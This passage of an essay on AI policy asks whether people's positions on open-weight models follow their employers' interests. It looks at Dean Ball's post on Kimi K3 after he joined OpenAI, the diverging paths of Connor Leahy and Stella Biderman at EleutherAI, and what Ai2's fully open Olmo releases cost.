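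Dean Ball's case looks most like an experiment. He had been a senior AI adviser at the White House, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) credits him as a co-author of the government's AI Action Plan. FedScoop quoted the plan in July 2025 as saying that the country needed "leading open models founded on American values". On 6 July 2026 he started at OpenAI, where his team would shape its internal rules and legislative proposals, according to his announcement, *That Untravell'd World* (2026). When Axios asked him about the move for *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he called frontier laboratories a new kind of institution and said he had an opportunity to shape one.

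Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten days after Ball started, and he posted six observations about it on X. He thought the model was very good and that distillation could not explain its performance. He said he might himself accept the publication of models that added this much risk. But he called open weights "inherently decelerationist", because they discourage investment in better models. He also thought that if they dominated, the result might be "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He guessed that the Trump administration would get agencies to issue warnings, not necessarily well justified, about Chinese models until regulated companies stopped using them.

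Many readers took this post as Ball speaking for OpenAI. Ball replied that most of them didn't know his earlier writing. He stood by his 2024 essays in favour of open AI and by his work in government. He had always said that frontier AI might one day be too dangerous to publish. He now thought that day had not arrived but was close, unless someone made a major breakthrough in safety. He didn't like this conclusion, but wrote that "an analyst must be honest about this". Mowshowitz reprints the post and most of the reply in *On Kimi K3*.

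We can check Ball's account against his earlier statements. The quotations in the first column below come from Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *On Civilizational Triumph* and Interconnects' early 2026 conversation *Dean Ball on open models and government control*.

| Subject | Before he joined OpenAI | The July 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 2024: the day may come when frontier AI is too dangerous to publish, "but we're not there yet" | Slightly more dangerous now; at some point people will notice |
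| Who would pay for open models | 2026: perhaps sovereign wealth and pension funds, "a socialist outcome" | The state, "full AI communism" |
| Effect on the market | 2026: a world where models become commodities would be "really bleak" | Open weights deter investment |
| Protection from government | 2026: "open weight is the insurance policy" | Some supporters like open weights because nobody can govern them |
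| Closed laboratories' interest | 2024: they might well profit from a ban on open models | Not mentioned |

The first three rows support Ball. He said he wrote the 2024 passage more than two years before his reply, which can't be right, because the essay discusses a model OpenAI released in September 2024. But he did write it long before he took the job. His economic worries also predate the job, although outsiders don't know when he and OpenAI began to talk. "Communism" was a stronger word than he had used in the earlier conversation, where he said the outcome he feared was "not communism".

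The last two rows look worse for him. In early 2026 he valued open weights as protection against a government that might want to control AI. In July he mentioned neither this benefit nor the commercial interest of closed laboratories, which he had pointed out before he worked for one. An author influenced by his job might well omit both, but so might anyone writing a quick post about a new model.

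The technology had also changed, because the strongest open model yet had just come out. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 70% chance Ball would write something like this post if the job had not affected his views, and an 85% chance if it had. An observer who started at even odds should then put the probability that the job affected his views at about 55%.

Mowshowitz defends Ball, writing that the post was entirely consistent with what Ball had said earlier in public and in private. Anyone can check the public statements, but the evidence for the private ones is the word of a sympathetic writer. Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI, added that the company does not tell its staff what to write. Even if so, an employer doesn't need to instruct people whose views it knew when it hired them. Better evidence that Ball was not delivering a company message came about a week later,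 when OpenAI signed the industry letter in favour of open weights.

Some critics responded to Ball's argument without mentioning his job. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued that both of his main claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Mowshowitz raised the objection that companies often give software away as infrastructure, as Google does with Android, but doubted that this could cover the current cost of models. A private company can also have its own reasons to publish, such as a shortage of computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that such a shortage made Moonshot stop taking new subscriptions within days.

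Nathan Lambert, who trained open models at Ai2 before leaving in 2026, thought Ball was right about investment. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he explains that cheap open models cut the closed laboratories' profits, so they have less to reinvest, and also lower what investors will pay for their shares. Both effects slow the development of the most advanced AI, but Lambert thinks this is good because it gives society more time to solve hard problems and leaves less power with a few companies. His agreement makes it less likely that Ball's premise came from the interests of Ball's employer, since Lambert's own interests favoured the opposite conclusion. It also shows that the premise doesn't settle the policy, because someone who wants AI to advance more slowly could accept it and favour open weights for that reason.

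Ball has since found it almost impossible to test ideas in public as he used to. He wrote that his account "is now a form of commercial speech, whether I like it or not". Readers are entitled to discount what he writes about OpenAI's competitors, but the experiments on self-interest in section 1 suggest they will probably discount it too much.

### Two paths from EleutherAI

Connor Leahy and Stella Biderman both worked at EleutherAI and came to different conclusions. In 2019, as a student, Leahy tried to rebuild GPT-2 and announced that he would release it, then changed his mind. He said he didn't think the model was very dangerous, but wanted to support the habit of thinking before releasing. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and publish the result. In 2021 he argued on EleutherAI's blog that publishing a large model would help safety, because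 researchers outside the big companies needed one to study and others could build their own anyway.

In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a safety company with private investors, and stepped back from EleutherAI. Conjecture adopted a policy of keeping research secret if it might speed up dangerous AI. By 2023 Leahy was calling for governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model.

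Leahy gave safety as his reason each time, and he first gave it before he had a company, so by the timing test he did not invent it to suit Conjecture. But the same reason led him to withhold a model in 2019, defend publication in 2021 and ask for strict limits in 2023, so it is little help in predicting his position without his estimate of the danger. That estimate could have risen because models improved or because he now worked among people who feared them, and the two happened together. A cap on computing power would restrict closed laboratories as well as open ones, so it is not an obvious way to protect sellers of closed models, though Conjecture might still have gained from a rule that held back larger competitors.

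Biderman saw the same advances as Leahy, but she stayed at EleutherAI, became its executive director and continued to release models. In 2023 she and her colleagues published Pythia, a set of 16 language models, with the training data, the code and 154 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) for each model. Their purpose was scientific. The checkpoints let other researchers study how a model learns.

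Her interests haven't reversed, so we learn little about her from the consistency test. EleutherAI is known for its open releases, and its backers have included Hugging Face and companies that rent out computers. Her response to evidence of harm is more useful. In 2025 EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed material about biological threats from a model's training data, then tried to fine-tune the knowledge back in. The model withstood much more fine-tuning than models with ordinary safeguards, although it could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. The researchers took the main objection to open weights seriously. But anyone who wanted to keep publishing, for whatever reason, would also have cause to do this work, so we can't use it to separate her motives.

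We can't treat Biderman as a control for Leahy either. They may have disagreed about the danger before Leahy left, and that may be why he left and Biderman stayed.

### What fuller openness costs

Pythia and Ai2's Olmo models are a useful benchmark for judging people who say they support openness for the sake of science. Ai2 publishes Olmo's weights, training data, code and checkpoints. In comparison, AMI Labs has promised only papers and part of its code, and Meta and DeepSeek publish weights but withhold the training data. Revealing training data carries risks for a developer, and checkpoints and usable code take staff time to prepare.

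Training costs far more than any of this. In early 2026, while he still worked at Ai2, Lambert told Ball that its budget was around $100 million, enough to train "decent models". He could already see his work falling behind the frontier. He told Interconnects' listeners that raising the money for another Ai2 would mostly mean "befriending a billionaire". The alternative was a consortium of companies that each gave a few million dollars because none could afford a model alone, which he thought might take a couple of years to organise.

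Ai2 began with money from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to its open models for science. Even the most open releases therefore get some funding from a company that sells a complementary product.

Olmo is costly, but it isn't a clear signal of Ai2's motives, because Ai2 loses almost no sales by publishing and its funders pay it to be open. It might well lose more money by closing its models. The cost to its staff is clearer, since engineers who can train language models could earn much more at a closed laboratory. Those who stay for years turn down money that someone indifferent to openness would probably take, though they may be doing so partly to build a reputation.

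Lambert kept his views after leaving Ai2. In July he wrote in Interconnects that publishing even Claude Mythos would have caused relatively minor harm, but that it was safer for the best closed models to stay several months ahead of open ones. He still writes a newsletter in which open models are a main subject, so he has an interest in their success whoever employs him now.
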